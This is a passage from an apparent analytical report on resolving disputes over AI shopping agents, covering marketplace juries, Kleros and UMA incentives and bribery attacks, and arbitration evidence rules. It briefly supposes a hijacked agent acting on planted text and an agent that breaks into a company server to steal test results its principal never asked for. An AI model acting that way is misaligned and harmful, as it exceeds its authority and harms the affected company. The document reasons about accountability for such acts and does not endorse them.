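On Xianyu, each side has 72 hours to submit evidence. The platform then picks 17 users at random, and the side that gets nine votes wins. By 2018 these juries were resolving more than half of the platform's disputes. Lin describes a 2019 case in which a Chinese court gave weight to a Xianyu verdict because it reflected the habits and attitudes of people who trade online.

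That is a sensible use of a jury, because the votes of seventeen bakers and wholesalers would be good evidence of whether their trade normally accepts another mill's flour. Xianyu's randomly chosen users would be less help with that question, or with whether a deployer took reasonable precautions against planted instructions. People who have used Xianyu's jury complain that some jurors vote without reading the evidence properly or lack the knowledge to assess it. Xianghubao dealt with the lack of knowledge by giving jurors an investigator's report, which could also work for agent disputes if someone independent wrote it.

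Meituan, a food-delivery company, uses volunteers to decide whether a restaurant's page should display a negative review that the restaurant disputes. Sixth Tone's *Eat, Click, Judge* reports that over 6 million users had registered, most of them students. Volunteers qualify by judging five mock cases and may receive coupons. If more than 11 people vote, the majority decides. Meituan makes the final decision if there is a tie or if 11 or fewer people vote.

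In one popular case, a restaurant put sliced carrots in a dish after the customer asked for none. Some users said jurors voted for whoever was funnier. One juror, Li Yunyi, said she often felt she was guessing what the majority thought instead of using her own judgment, though Meituan offers no reward for matching it. She also noticed that couriers, who are often at the centre of these disputes, have no say in them. A dispute between an AI agent's principal and a merchant could similarly leave out a third party affected by it.

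Researchers know less about how jurors respond to evidence. *How Does Evidence Persuade Crowd Jurors?* (Li, Wang and Lu, 2026) studies this using real disputes from a second-hand marketplace. Its framework separates "central" cues, which persuade people who think carefully about an argument, from "peripheral" cues, which work as shortcuts. It also allows for jurors who look for evidence to confirm what they already believe. The distinction between central and peripheral cues matters because an AI agent could easily produce a long, polished complaint with dozens of screenshots, which might sway jurors who rely on shortcuts.

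In 10,000 eBay disputes that Tsurel and colleagues examined, buyers tended to do worse if their first message had almost any distinctive style, polite or rude, and better if it made a plain request such as "Can you send me the...". This is only a correlation, and buyers with weak cases may write differently.

### A simulated jury

If volunteers are slow or scarce, a platform may want to simulate them. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 6,000 disputes for *CyberJurors* from an e-commerce platform where, as on Xianyu, 17 people vote on each case. The average case included 14 images and about one video. Buyers submitted more than twice as much evidence as sellers, but submitting more evidence did not reliably lead to a win, and sellers won 62.6 per cent of the cases.

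The system gives 17 AI jurors different personas. Each juror works out what the dispute is about, picks the piece of evidence most likely to matter, examines it and repeats this up to three times for each side. The juror then looks for contradictions and votes. The jurors then read a summary of one another's reasons, consult guidelines drawn from earlier verdicts and may vote again, for up to three rounds.

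On the test cases, the system agreed with the human majority 72.9 per cent of the time, compared with 63.5 per cent for the best single AI model. Always answering "seller" would have matched 62.6 per cent of verdicts in the full dataset, and 12 of the 14 single models scored lower than that.

The improvement is much smaller on another of Sun and colleagues' measures, which averages each system's success rate on cases that buyers won with its rate on cases that sellers won. CyberJurors scored 70.0 per cent on this measure and the best single model, GPT-5.2-Chat, scored 68.8. If the test cases had the same mix of winners as the whole dataset, these scores imply that GPT-5.2-Chat matched the jury in about 90 per cent of the buyers' wins but only 48 per cent of the sellers'. For CyberJurors, the figures would be about 58 and 82 per cent. Most of the gain therefore seems to have come from ruling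 for sellers more often, which helped on this platform's cases but might not help on another's.

The system was also weakest in close disputes, where a jury is most useful. Its predicted vote counts were off by 4.7 votes on average, enough to turn an 11–6 win into a loss. In one group of disputes that people had decided 11–6, the AI jurors' first votes produced the same winner only 37 per cent of the time. Discussion raised this to about 46 per cent, still worse than a coin toss. Newer models may well do better, but even perfect agreement would only reproduce the verdicts of volunteers, some of whom had not read the evidence.

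### What carries over to disputes about agents

Marketplaces have several practices worth copying. They ask buyers and sellers to negotiate first, let software decide the obvious cases and have people decide the rest. They also control the money, so a winner does not have to chase anyone for payment. Taobao's linked payment service, Alipay, holds the buyer's payment until the buyer confirms receipt, and Taobao can take a refund from the deposit that each seller pays.

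Holding the payment protects the buyer only if they discover the problem before the money is released. In Liu's account of the seed market on Taobao, Alipay held payments for at most 15 days, but buyers of rose seeds could not tell for months whether the seeds were genuine. Counterfeits flooded the market until it collapsed. Losses may take just as long to appear when an AI agent writes faulty code or signs its user up for a yearly subscription.

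Most disputes about goods also involve a physical object and often a tracking number, but these can leave the important fact unknown. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service, which hears complaints against financial firms, accepted in one case that eBay's payment company could not know what condition an item was in when it was sent or received. When an agent deletes a file or misreads an instruction, there may be no outside record at all. eBay can read the messages between a buyer and seller, but the marketplace would never have seen the bakery owner's conversation with her agent.

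Patterns are easier to find if one company's agent serves many people, but somebody has to collect the complaints in one place. The pattern in eight complaints about empty boxes was visible because they were all on eBay. If nobody collects their complaints, eight bakeries whose agents bought the wrong flour from eight wholesalers might each think they were unlucky.

### When the platform owns the agent

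A marketplace that also supplies the shopping agent might see the conversation, but it would have a conflict of interest, which might be a worse problem. If the agent buys the wrong flour, the marketplace has to decide whether its own product failed, using logs it keeps and rules it wrote. Blaming the owner's vague instruction would save it that refund and perhaps 100,000 more to customers with the same complaint.

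Taobao already has a milder version of this conflict. Lin describes it as both a third party to disputes over fraudulent goods and the referee who decides whether the goods are fraudulent, and thinks this dual role often leads it to do nothing. In one case, a buyer, Huang Ziying, complained that a Sony phone was counterfeit. Taobao rejected the complaint, and he sued both the seller and Taobao. A Beijing court found his evidence insufficient, and he lost again on appeal. In a related case, another court ordered the seller to pay triple damages but did not hold Taobao liable.

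Using a jury does not remove the platform's conflict of interest. Taobao's jurors heard some cases in which sellers thought the platform had penalised them unfairly, but Taobao chose the procedure, and the losing party could ask Taobao's employees to re-examine the case. Taobao also let users vote on some of its rules, but it selected which ones, and these concerned users' relations with each other, not with Taobao.

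Outside review may be limited too. In another British case, eBay took money back from a woman who had sold a trailer. The Financial Ombudsman Service agreed that the trailer seemed to be a vehicle, which eBay's guarantee excludes. But it could not say whether the ruling was fair, because eBay's marketplace had made the ruling and the ombudsman could consider only the payment company. eBay eventually refunded her. In a third complaint to the ombudsman, a seller said she had been told her case was strong, lost both the item and the money, and then received contradictory advice about whether she could appeal.

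An independent body should therefore decide disputes about a platform's own agent, or at least hear appeals, and it should have access to the logs. The platform can still offer a quick refund first, and it has a commercial reason to do so because customers who lose disputes may leave. Tsurel and colleagues found that 12 per cent of eBay buyers who lost a dispute bought nothing in the next seven weeks, compared with 9 per cent of those who won. But this gives a platform a reason to please good customers, whether or not they are right, and no reason to compensate someone who has never bought anything there.

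## Paid anonymous jurors: Kleros and UMA

A platform that sells its own shopping agent could use Kleros or UMA to have disputes about the agent decided by people it neither employs nor chooses. Both services run on blockchains, which are public ledgers that no single company controls. Their anonymous jurors deposit tokens, and they gain by voting with the majority and lose by voting against it. Taobao's volunteers earned the same points however they voted, so they had no financial reason to guess how other jurors would vote.

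Kleros opened in 2018 and had completed more than 1,500 disputes by 2023, according to *Decentralized justice* (2023), a review whose authors include members of the Kleros Cooperative. Taobao's jury completed that many in about a day and a half.

### From escrow to ruling

Kleros can decide disputes only between people who have agreed to use it. *Kleros* (Lesaege, Ast and George, 2019), the service's own technical paper, describes a procedure that would work as follows if the bakery's owner and the flour wholesaler had agreed to it.

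The owner's agent pays the $580 into escrow. A smart contract, a program on the blockchain, holds the money and releases it under fixed rules. The contract specifies one of Kleros's specialised courts, the number of jurors and the possible rulings, such as "refund the buyer" or "pay the seller". If the owner accepts the flour, the contract pays the wholesaler. If she disputes it, the money stays in escrow, and the contract can require each side to deposit the jurors' fees. A side that doesn't deposit them loses automatically.

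People who want to serve as jurors stake a token called PNK in the courts of their choice. Nobody checks their identity or expertise. The program picks staked tokens at random, so a person with 2,000 of the 10,000 tokens in a court has a 20 per cent chance of getting each vote, and may get more than one. Opening more accounts therefore doesn't improve a person's chances, but buying and staking more tokens does.

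The jurors read both sides' evidence and vote. In courts with hidden voting, each juror first submits a scrambled version of the vote, which locks in the choice without showing it, and reveals the vote after the others have submitted theirs. The option with the most votes wins. The loser can appeal to a new panel with twice as many jurors plus one, so successive appeals from a panel of three go to panels of seven, 15 and 31. After the last ruling, the program pays the winner. Jurors in every round who voted for the final result collect their fees, plus the fees and part of the stakes of those who voted against it.

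The owner would not have to chase the wholesaler for her refund, but the escrow contains only the price of the flour, so she could not get compensation for her two days of lost bread unless the wholesaler had deposited something extra. The person from the gym's waitlist could not use Kleros because they had no contract with Andrew.

### What the jurors are paid to do

Say that a juror who votes for the winning outcome earns a fee *f* and an average bonus *r* from the jurors who lose, while a juror who votes for the losing outcome forfeits *d*. A juror who thinks an outcome will win with probability *q* can expect this from voting for it:

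q(f + r) − (1 − q)d

If the fee is $5, the bonus $3 and the loss $10, the formula becomes 18q − 10, so voting pays on average only if *q* exceeds about 0.56. (The bonus actually varies in Kleros, and nobody gets one when the vote is unanimous.)

A juror who tosses a coin has a *q* of 0.5 and loses $1 on average. If reading the evidence raises *q* to 0.8, the juror makes $4.40 instead. Reading is worth the $5.40 difference, or about 16 minutes to someone who values their time at $20 an hour. Once the program has picked a juror, abstaining costs at least as much as voting for the losing side, so the juror does best to vote for whichever outcome looks more likely to win.

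The payment formula doesn't depend on which side is right, so jurors who all voted for the wrong side would be paid the same as if they had all voted for the right one. A juror who thinks the owner is right but expects the wholesaler to win therefore has a financial reason to vote for the wholesaler.

Kleros relies on focal points, or Schelling points, to make jurors' predictions of each other's votes match the truth. The game theorist Thomas Schelling asked people when and where they would try to meet a stranger in New York if the two could not communicate. The most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal, which has no advantage except that people expect each other to think of it. Lesaege and colleagues expect honesty and fairness to stand out to jurors in the same way. So the payments produce true rulings only if each juror expects the others to give the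 true answer.

One critic quoted Schelling's own warning that focal points depend on the time, the place and the people. The company agreed in its reply, Cyberjustice Laboratory's *Kleros*, but argued that the disputes it receives usually have an option that separate jurors can recognise as fairer.

### The usual flour and the unreadable log

The outcome of the flour dispute could depend on who the jurors were. Bakers would know that 11 per cent flour makes weak dough, and would expect each other to know it, so they might converge on "this is not the usual flour". Jurors in a general shopping court might think the obvious answer was that the bags matched the order. Both panels would be voting profitably and perhaps sincerely, and the owner would win or lose depending on which court the contract named.

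Kleros had the same difficulty in its 2018 pilot, *Doges on Trial*, which asked jurors whether pictures showed a "doge", the internet's name for a Shiba Inu dog. Somebody submitted a portrait of Leonardo Loredan, a doge of Venice. Kleros's *Doges on Trial Part 3* points out that a juror who knew Venetian history might still vote no because they expected other jurors not to know it. Explanatory text on such pictures seemed to help jurors reach an informed answer.

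An agent log that only experts can read is a harder case. Imagine that three jurors must decide whether planted text caused an agent to place an order. One is a security engineer, who can see from the log that it did not. But the log contains a lot of alarming text, and she thinks each of the other jurors has a 70 per cent chance of blaming it. She will be in the majority if at least one of them votes as she does, which has a 51 per cent chance if she votes for the right answer and a 91 per cent chance if she votes for the wrong one. By the formula above, she would lose 82 cents on average by voting for the right answer and earn $6.38 by voting for the wrong one.

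In the online discussion *Cryptoeconomics in Kleros*, Jon, who worked on such incentives at the Ethereum Foundation, raised a version of this objection. He worried that Kleros would reward "groupthink" when a juror had an argument that might change the others' minds. Kleros answered that jurors on appeal can read the explanations from earlier rounds. That changes the engineer's expected payoffs considerably. If she expects an appeal in which her explanation would give the right answer an 80 per cent chance of winning, voting for it has an expected gain of $4.40, and voting for the wrong answer has an expected loss of $6.40.

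The reply works if somebody will pay for the appeal and the later jurors can follow the explanation. For a technical log, giving every juror a plain-language report from an independent expert at the start would be safer. Better juror selection could also help. Kleros (2026) describes ongoing work on digital credentials that would identify jurors with particular skills or experience.

### A bribe that may cost nothing

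The best-known attack on these incentives is a bribe that the briber pays only if the attack fails. Andrew Miller conceived it, and Vitalik Buterin, a founder of Ethereum, explained it in *The P + epsilon Attack* (2015). Buterin's earlier proposal for a truth-telling token had inspired this kind of voting.

In the simplest game, jurors receive an amount P for voting with the majority and nothing otherwise. Suppose the owner deserves to win. The wholesaler promises, through a smart contract, that if it loses, it will pay P plus a little more (epsilon) to everyone who voted for it. If P is $8 and epsilon is $1, a juror faces these payments:

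| | You vote for the owner | You vote for the wholesaler |
|---|---|---|
| The majority votes for the owner | $8 | $9, from the bribe |
| The majority votes for the wholesaler | $0 | $8 |

In both rows of the table, a juror earns more by voting for the wholesaler. If all the jurors reason this way, the wholesaler wins and owes them nothing. The table leaves out a juror whose single vote would decide the result. That juror earns $8 either way and has no reason to take the bribe.

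Larger deposits make the attack more expensive. If jurors on the losing side also forfeit $10, the wholesaler has to promise more than $18 instead of more than $8. Appeals raise the cost of an attack much further in Kleros, because a lone honest juror on a corrupted panel would collect all the other jurors' deposits if a later panel reversed the result. The briber has to outbid that prize for every juror, so the money it must set aside grows with roughly the square of the panel's size. With $10 deposits, it must set aside about $90 for three jurors and about $40,000 for 63.

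However, a briber can limit the promise to whichever round turns out to be the last. Appeals are also expensive for honest parties. At $5 a juror, five rounds ending with a panel of 63 cost $595, which is more than the flour cost. The winner may get the fees back, but has to pay them up front.

Hidden votes keep jurors from copying each other, but do little against bribes paid after the votes become public. They also cannot stop a juror from credibly announcing how they will vote. In the discussion with Jon, Kleros acknowledged that a juror can set up a smart contract that destroys their own deposit unless they vote as promised.

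The last resort is a fork, in which honest users copy the system without the attacker's tokens and switch to the copy. But contracts that already depend on the old version would still follow the attacker's ruling, so a fork might save Kleros without returning the owner's $580.

Buterin thought that schemes like this might work in practice despite the flaw in theory, if enough participants were altruistic.

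### Dogs, cats and bribes

Kleros could test that in *Doges on Trial*, which used real cryptocurrency. Users submitted pictures to a list, other users could challenge them, and jurors who had staked tokens decided the challenges. Kleros reports that by 23 October 2018 users had submitted 1,035 pictures and disputed 135 of them. Jurors had staked tokens from 49 addresses and cast 905 votes. Of 189 rounds of voting, 155 were unanimous, so most of the disputed pictures were probably easy to judge.

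About 70 per cent of all votes were for "not doge", but Kleros calculated that a lazy juror who always voted that way would have lost about 49 more deposits than they gained, because jurors win no deposits when the vote is unanimous. The calculation leaves out the fee jurors received for each vote.

Eleven pictures that contained both a Shiba Inu and a cat were harder to judge. Two got onto the list in early August, but jurors rejected the other nine, most of the later ones unanimously. Kleros describes this as a sort of precedent, and predictable rulings do help people decide whether to file a claim. But the court's written policy required only that a picture contain a doge, and these did, so the jurors seem to have settled on a convention that contradicted the rule they were supposed to apply.

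Kleros also studied bribes. Submitters who simply wrote promises of payment on their pictures won few votes. In seven other disputes, smart contracts guaranteed P + epsilon payments. Kleros's *Doges On Trial Curated List Observations Part 2* reports that about a fifth of the 163 votes covered by a guarantee went to the briber. In the largest test, the sixth and last round of one dispute, the briber got 24 of 122 votes. The briber won two rounds by 2–1 but lost both on appeal, one of them 14–0 before jurors who were offered no bribe.

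Kleros calculated that if the holders of half the tokens had been willing to take the bribe, the chance of so few jurors accepting it would have been less than one in a million. The calculation treats each vote as independent, although some jurors cast several. Of ten jurors who voted at least twice in these disputes, eight voted the same way every time, so the evidence reflects the attitudes of only a few people. Kleros recognises this, and adds that the early jurors were mostly people who wanted the project to succeed. Several jurors said the bribes were too small.

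The result is therefore encouraging only for small bribes offered to enthusiasts. A company that expected 100,000 customers to make the same $60 complaint could afford to offer much larger bribes in the first case.

### Mendoza and Lemon

The Supreme Court of the Argentine province of Mendoza has agreed to try Kleros as an adviser. Under the Suprema Corte de Justicia de Mendoza's *Convenio Marco de Colaboración y Asistencia* (2024), Kleros and a local court in Lavalle agree on which consumer cases and disputes between neighbours to include. The court removes the parties' names where possible and sends the cases to Kleros, whose jurors vote on them. The judge can consider the jurors' vote and arguments but need not follow or mention them.

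This protects the parties from a bad vote. But the agreement also lets the judge decide whether to tell them that Kleros took part, and if they aren't told, they can't respond to the jurors' argument. The arrangement would be more informative as an experiment if the judge wrote a ruling before seeing the jurors' answer. Otherwise, agreement between the two might only show that the jurors persuaded the judge.

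*Kleros and Decentralized Justice* (Ast, 2024) describes an earlier test based on a real car accident, in which the jurors unanimously reached the same result as the court, with similar reasoning. This is weak evidence of accuracy because it was one case and Federico Ast is Kleros's founder and chief executive. An evaluation of the Mendoza pilot also has a connection to the company, since Florencia Brusco wrote it as a Kleros fellow, according to Kleros's *Florencia Brusco*.

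Lemon, a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange, uses Kleros for ordinary customer complaints. CriptoTendencias' *Lemon descentraliza la justicia en materia de consumo* reports that the service mainly covers claims of up to $100. A customer whose complaint Lemon has rejected can send it to the jurors from the app, with photographs, video or audio, and should get a decision in four to ten days. Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI*, whose three authors all hold positions at Kleros, tested AI models on 99 of Lemon's claims. It reports that the company's disputes involve unauthorised withdrawals, failed transfers and contested charges.

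Customers may well benefit from a second opinion that takes them little effort. Lemon cannot choose the jurors, which avoids part of the repeat-customer problem in arbitration, although it can stop using Kleros if it dislikes the results. Kleros advertises 90 per cent user retention at Lemon, but people stay with an exchange for many reasons.

Neither the doge pictures nor the Mendoza pilot was designed to test disputes over AI agents. Lemon's contested charges are closer, since a customer might deny authorising a payment that an agent made. Jurors could fairly easily check the payment against a clear spending limit, but $100 would not pay for much expert study of the agent's log.

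### UMA and the president's suit

Unlike a court, UMA treats a claim as true unless somebody pays to challenge it. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) describes the steps. Someone makes a claim about the world and deposits a bond. If nobody objects during a set period, the claim stands. If somebody does, it can go to a vote of UMA token holders.

UMA's best-known customer is Polymarket, a website where people bet on events. Wen and colleagues found 558 disputed events among about 140,600 on the site in October 2025, or about 0.4 per cent, so the system seldom needs a vote. A company whose AI agent places orders could use the same method, posting a bond with its claim that an order followed the customer's instruction. But an unchallenged claim could still be wrong, because customers might not notice a mistake before the deadline and strangers might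 not know there was anything to challenge.

Polymarket's disputes can also depend on the meaning of a word. In 2025 it took bets on whether Volodymyr Zelenskyy, Ukraine's president, would wear a suit between 22 May and 30 June. He then attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Some traders called this a suit, while others objected that it lacked a tie or a matching set. Users proposed and disputed both answers, and the token vote ended in "No". Trading volume exceeded $200 million, but this counts every purchase and sale, so it is larger than the sum at risk.

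Traders complained of centralised control and subjective interpretation. Hart Lambur, UMA's co-founder, denied manipulation. The case closely resembles the flour dispute, because everyone could see what Zelenskyy had worn, and more photographs would not have settled what "suit" meant. An adjudicator could have asked how tailors or newspapers use the word, or what the market's rules implied. Token holders could do that too, but UMA's incentives give them reason to care mainly about how other token holders will vote.

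UMA also defends against corrupt voting by paying voters in a token that, as *Schelling Coin Bribery Bidding Wars* explains, should lose value if people learn that the system has gone wrong. A voter with $10 million in tokens would lose $2 million if a corrupt ruling cut the price by a fifth. That is a strong deterrent unless the voter also stands to win $5 million from the bet. The defence is even weaker for a question like the suit, where nobody can prove that the majority was dishonest.

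### When a few people hold the votes

Wen and colleagues warn that a small group could determine UMA's results if voting power became concentrated or few token holders voted. Kleros has the same weakness. During *Doges on Trial*, the largest address held 32 per cent of the staked tokens in the median session, or 26 per cent excluding the first three sessions. Those figures may understate the concentration, since one person can own several addresses.

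Appeals help only while honest jurors hold most of the stake. Someone with 40 per cent of a court's tokens has about a 35 per cent chance of controlling a panel of three, but only a 5 per cent chance with a panel of 63. If they hold 60 per cent, their chance rises from 65 per cent on the small panel to about 95 per cent on the large one.

An insurance dispute led to an allegation of this kind. After the cryptocurrency UST lost its fixed value against the dollar, Unslashed Finance policyholders filed many claims, some of which went to Kleros. *The Kleros experiment has failed*, by deepfivalue, alleges that a Kleros insider with money in the insurance pool cast more than half of the votes in several rounds of one case and helped defeat the claim. The writer took part in that case and admits to being biased. In *Transparency report for $PNK*, a member of Kleros's forum thought there was good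 evidence that a core team member had increased their stake in the court, but asked whether this was an attack or a counter-attack.

The allegation remains unproven, but it points to a gap in the rules that exists whether or not it is true. An arbitrator with money in an insurance pool would normally have to disclose it or withdraw from a case about that pool. As *Decentralized justice* acknowledges, systems like Kleros have no trusted party who could exclude jurors with an interest in the result, and anonymous jurors cannot easily disclose such an interest.

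The same claimant says that the insurer published a ten-day waiting period after the claim had begun, and that jurors took it into account. If so, a fingerprint of the original terms, like the one the Legal Context Protocol puts in a payment record, would have shown which version applied, but it would not have changed who held the votes.

Kyriakides, Manolova and Zacharopoulos (2026) write in *Decentralised Justice* that people who can afford larger stakes often dominate Kleros's juror pools, and that some treat jury service as a way to earn a return on their tokens. They think majority voting suits disputes with clear facts or rules better than those involving competing values. For agent disputes, that favours using staked jurors to decide whether a parcel arrived or a purchase exceeded $600, and being more careful about using them to decide what counts as "usual" or "reasonable".

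### Whether a court would enforce the vote

If the disputed money is in escrow, Kleros needs no court because the smart contract pays the winner. A winner who wants money from a bank account needs a court to enforce the decision. In May 2021 a Mexican court enforced an award that incorporated the result of a Kleros vote. Wolters Kluwer's *Decentralised Justice and the New York Convention*, which relies on an account by Maxime Chevalier, stresses that the award came from a human arbitrator who had adopted the jurors' decision. The case therefore does not show that a court would enforce a Kleros vote without an arbitrator's award.

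The article identifies several obstacles under the New York Convention. An award must have a legal seat, meaning a country whose law governs the arbitration, but a vote by jurors in several countries may have none. Some courts may find an arbitration clause in a smart contract too vague if it names no seat or procedure. A losing party can also object that it had no proper chance to present its case, especially if the jurors were anonymous.

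The Mexican approach could solve the first problem, since a human arbitrator can issue the award in a particular country. But it would offer little protection if the arbitrator just copied the vote, as the one in Mexico apparently did. The article favors a proposal under which an arbitrator checks that the procedure was fair and the result makes sense before issuing an award. This would give the parties someone they could challenge for bias, but a two-hour review at $150 an hour would cost $300, more than half the price of the flour.

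A rule that Argentina adopted in 2025 suggests a cheaper arrangement for consumers. According to Baker McKenzie's *Argentina*, Provision 893/2025 recognises electronic procedures and makes a client ombudsman's opinion on a complaint binding if the consumer accepts it. A Kleros vote would presumably have this effect only if an ombudsman adopted it. But the same principle would suit paid jurors well, because a company could promise to honour their decision while leaving a dissatisfied customer free to go elsewhere.

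## What evidence arbitrators may hear and how they weigh it

Suppose the bakery's owner goes to arbitration against the company that sold her the purchasing agent. She brings a screenshot of her instruction and photographs of flat loaves. The company brings the agent log, the stored record of the agent's inputs, messages, tool calls and outputs. The company also has an internal test in which the agent accepted an unwanted substitute in 0.5 per cent of 10,000 orders.

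Evidence is relevant if it makes a disputed fact more or less likely, and material if that fact could affect the result. The photographs are relevant to how much bread the owner lost, but they are not material if her contract validly limits compensation to the price of the flour. Evidence is admissible if the adjudicator may consider it. The weight of admitted evidence is how much it influences the decision.

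Courts in common-law countries developed strict rules of admissibility partly because they feared that jurors would give unreliable evidence too much weight. Arbitration has no jury, and an arbitrator usually has to read a document before deciding whether to exclude it. Arbitrators therefore tend to admit doubtful evidence and give it little weight.

### The rules on paper

The American Arbitration Association's *Commercial Arbitration Rules and Mediation Procedures* (2022) let the parties offer any relevant and material evidence, and state that "conformity to legal rules of evidence shall not be necessary". The arbitrator may exclude irrelevant or repetitive evidence and must take account of legal privilege, which protects communications such as those between lawyer and client. Article 19 of UNCITRAL's Model Law on International Commercial Arbitration also lets arbitrators decide whether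 evidence is admissible, relevant and material, and how much weight to give it, unless the parties have agreed on their own procedure.

The International Bar Association's *IBA Rules on the Taking of Evidence in International Arbitration* (2021) are more detailed, but they apply only if the parties or the arbitrators adopt them. Article 9 gives arbitrators the same general power but requires them to exclude evidence for listed reasons, including irrelevance, privilege, an unreasonable burden on the party that would have to produce it, and commercial or technical secrecy that the arbitrators find compelling. The rules define a document to include programs and "data of any kind", which covers logs and test results.

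American law also gives arbitrators a reason to admit evidence when in doubt. Under section 10(a)(3) of the Federal Arbitration Act, a court may annul an award if the arbitrators refused to hear "evidence pertinent and material to the controversy". Courts annul awards on this ground only when the refusal made the hearing fundamentally unfair. *Hoteles Condado Beach v. Union de Tronquistas* (1985) concerned a hotel employee's dismissal. The arbitrator admitted the transcript of an earlier criminal trial but gave it no weight, although the employer had no other evidence of what had happened. A federal appeals court treated this as a refusal to hear the evidence and upheld the annulment of the award.

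| Exhibit | AAA rule and UNCITRAL Article 19 | IBA Rules | US ground for annulment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent log | The arbitrator can read it without formal proof that it is a proper business record | The company must supply it in a form the owner can reasonably use | Refusing to look at the only record of the order would be risky |
| Internal test result | The arbitrator decides how closely the tests resemble the flour order | The company can object that it is a trade secret; the arbitrator can exclude it or restrict who sees it | Excluding it would be risky if nothing else shows a known defect |
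| Screenshot | The arbitrator can accept it without technical proof of its origin | The arbitrator can ask to inspect the original | Excluding a second screenshot of the same message would be safe |

American courts usually will not correct the opposite mistake, in which an arbitrator admits a worthless technical report and believes it. The parties therefore depend heavily on the arbitrator's ability to judge how much weight evidence deserves.

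### Evidence that an agent stole

The owner might tell a new agent to find out why the old one bought the wrong flour, and the new agent might break into the company's server and copy the test results. Article 9 of the IBA Rules allows arbitrators to exclude illegally obtained evidence but doesn't require them to. *Admissibility of Hacked Evidence in International Arbitration* (Kluwer Arbitration Blog, 2021) compared the main institutions' rules and found that those of the International Chamber of Commerce did not address admissibility, while several others left it to the arbitrators. Wygladala and Kirtley, of the law firm Aceris, conclude that arbitrators balance a party's right to be heard against privacy and the duty of good faith. They add that admitting such evidence may make the award harder to enforce.

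Who took a document seems to affect whether arbitrators admit it. In *Methanex v. United States* (2005), the arbitrators excluded papers obtained for the claimant's benefit by trespassing and searching a lobbying group's rubbish. In *Caratube v. Kazakhstan*, another tribunal admitted government documents that unknown hackers had put online, except for the privileged ones.

It would be safer to treat the agent's break-in as the owner's own, even if she says she never asked for it, and to make her request the test results from the company. If arbitrators accepted that excuse, principals would have a reason to give their agents vague instructions and then use whatever the agents stole.

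### Proposed Rule 707

In American federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires a judge to check an expert's methods before a jury hears the opinion. The rule works less well when a witness without expertise presents software's conclusion. Suppose the wholesaler's bookkeeper puts the bakery agent's log into a chatbot and testifies that the chatbot found no planted text. In an abstract included in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin writes that no rule squarely prevents a witness from reporting that ChatGPT identified the culprit.

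The federal judiciary's evidence committee drafted Rule 707 to close this gap. The committee voted 8–1 to publish a first version, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. That version applied Rule 702's tests to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert. A revised draft, in the committee chair's *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), covers "artificial intelligence" instead. Whoever offers the output would have to show that it helps the judge or jury, is based on sufficient data, and comes from reliable methods reliably applied to the case. This would ordinarily take an expert, though convincing validation tests could be enough in exceptional cases. The other side would also get advance notice.

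Most of an agent log would probably fall outside the rule. An entry recording that the agent accepted an offer at 10:04 is not an opinion, and a human witness could report the same event without being an expert. An AI system's conclusion that planted text caused the agent to accept is much closer to expert testimony.

The main objections concerned the rule's scope and whether courts need it. The Washington Legal Foundation (WLF, 2026), a free-market legal group, pointed out that "machine-generated" literally includes a computer printout. The American Bar Association called the proposal redundant because the rules on experts already cover sophisticated computer analysis, according to Lexvisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). Some commenters saw no existing problem, but the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that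 parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. Others worried that the rule would encourage parties to omit experts. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, answered that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.

In May 2026 the committee decided to consult technical experts in the autumn rather than publish the revised draft for comment. According to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026), no version could take effect for more than three years. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

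Rule 707 would not bind arbitrators even if it took effect, but they could borrow from the committee's draft note. Under that note, judges should consider whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, what records it keeps and deletes, whether its output is reproducible, and whether independent evaluators and the opposing party have had access. These points would help an arbitrator weigh the company's 0.5 per cent figure. For example, if all 10,000 test orders specified an exact product code, the result is weak evidence of how the agent handles an order for "the usual flour".

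Error rates matter just as much for an AI tool that analyses logs. Suppose one reports that planted text caused the flour order. In tests, the tool reported planted text as the cause in 90 per cent of cases where it was and 20 per cent of cases where it wasn't, so the report is 4.5 times as likely if planted text was the cause than if it wasn't. An arbitrator who had put the chance at 20 per cent should now put it at about 53 per cent. If the false alarm rate were 60 per cent instead of 20, the chance would rise only to about 27 per cent. The report could be worded the same in both cases, so an arbitrator who doesn't know the error rates can't tell how much weight to give it.

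### Horizon and the presumption about computers

English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless someone produces evidence that it wasn't. Between the mid-1980s and 2000, prosecutors who relied on a computer record had to prove that the machine had been working. Parliament repealed that requirement in 1999, after the Law Commission criticised it, and the older presumption applied again.

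Horizon, the accounting system Fujitsu supplied to the Post Office, showed shortfalls at many branches that the sub-postmasters running them could not explain. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people of offences such as theft and false accounting in cases that involved Horizon data. Defendants could have rebutted the legal presumption that computers work correctly by showing that Horizon had faults, but Fujitsu and the Post Office held the records of its bugs.

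In 2019 the High Court found that bugs had caused discrepancies in branch accounts, and that the original version of Horizon had not been "remotely robust". The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in 2024. The presumption was only part of the cause, and the Court of Appeal put much of the blame on the Post Office's failure to investigate and disclose Horizon's problems. A stricter rule of evidence would have helped mainly by making the Post Office prove that Horizon worked before anyone had to find a particular bug.

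In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on changing the presumption, but only for criminal proceedings. Such a reform would leave it in place for civil claims, including claims about agents. However, the Arbitration Act 1996 lets arbitrators in England decide whether to apply strict rules of evidence.

The presumption that a computer worked properly fits an AI agent poorly. The logging software may work perfectly and accurately record that the agent misread its instruction. In a dispute over an ordinary purchase, arbitrators can reasonably presume that the clock and the database worked. But when the owner's complaint is that the model failed, presuming that it worked properly would come close to deciding the case.

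### Fake exhibits and false claims of fakery

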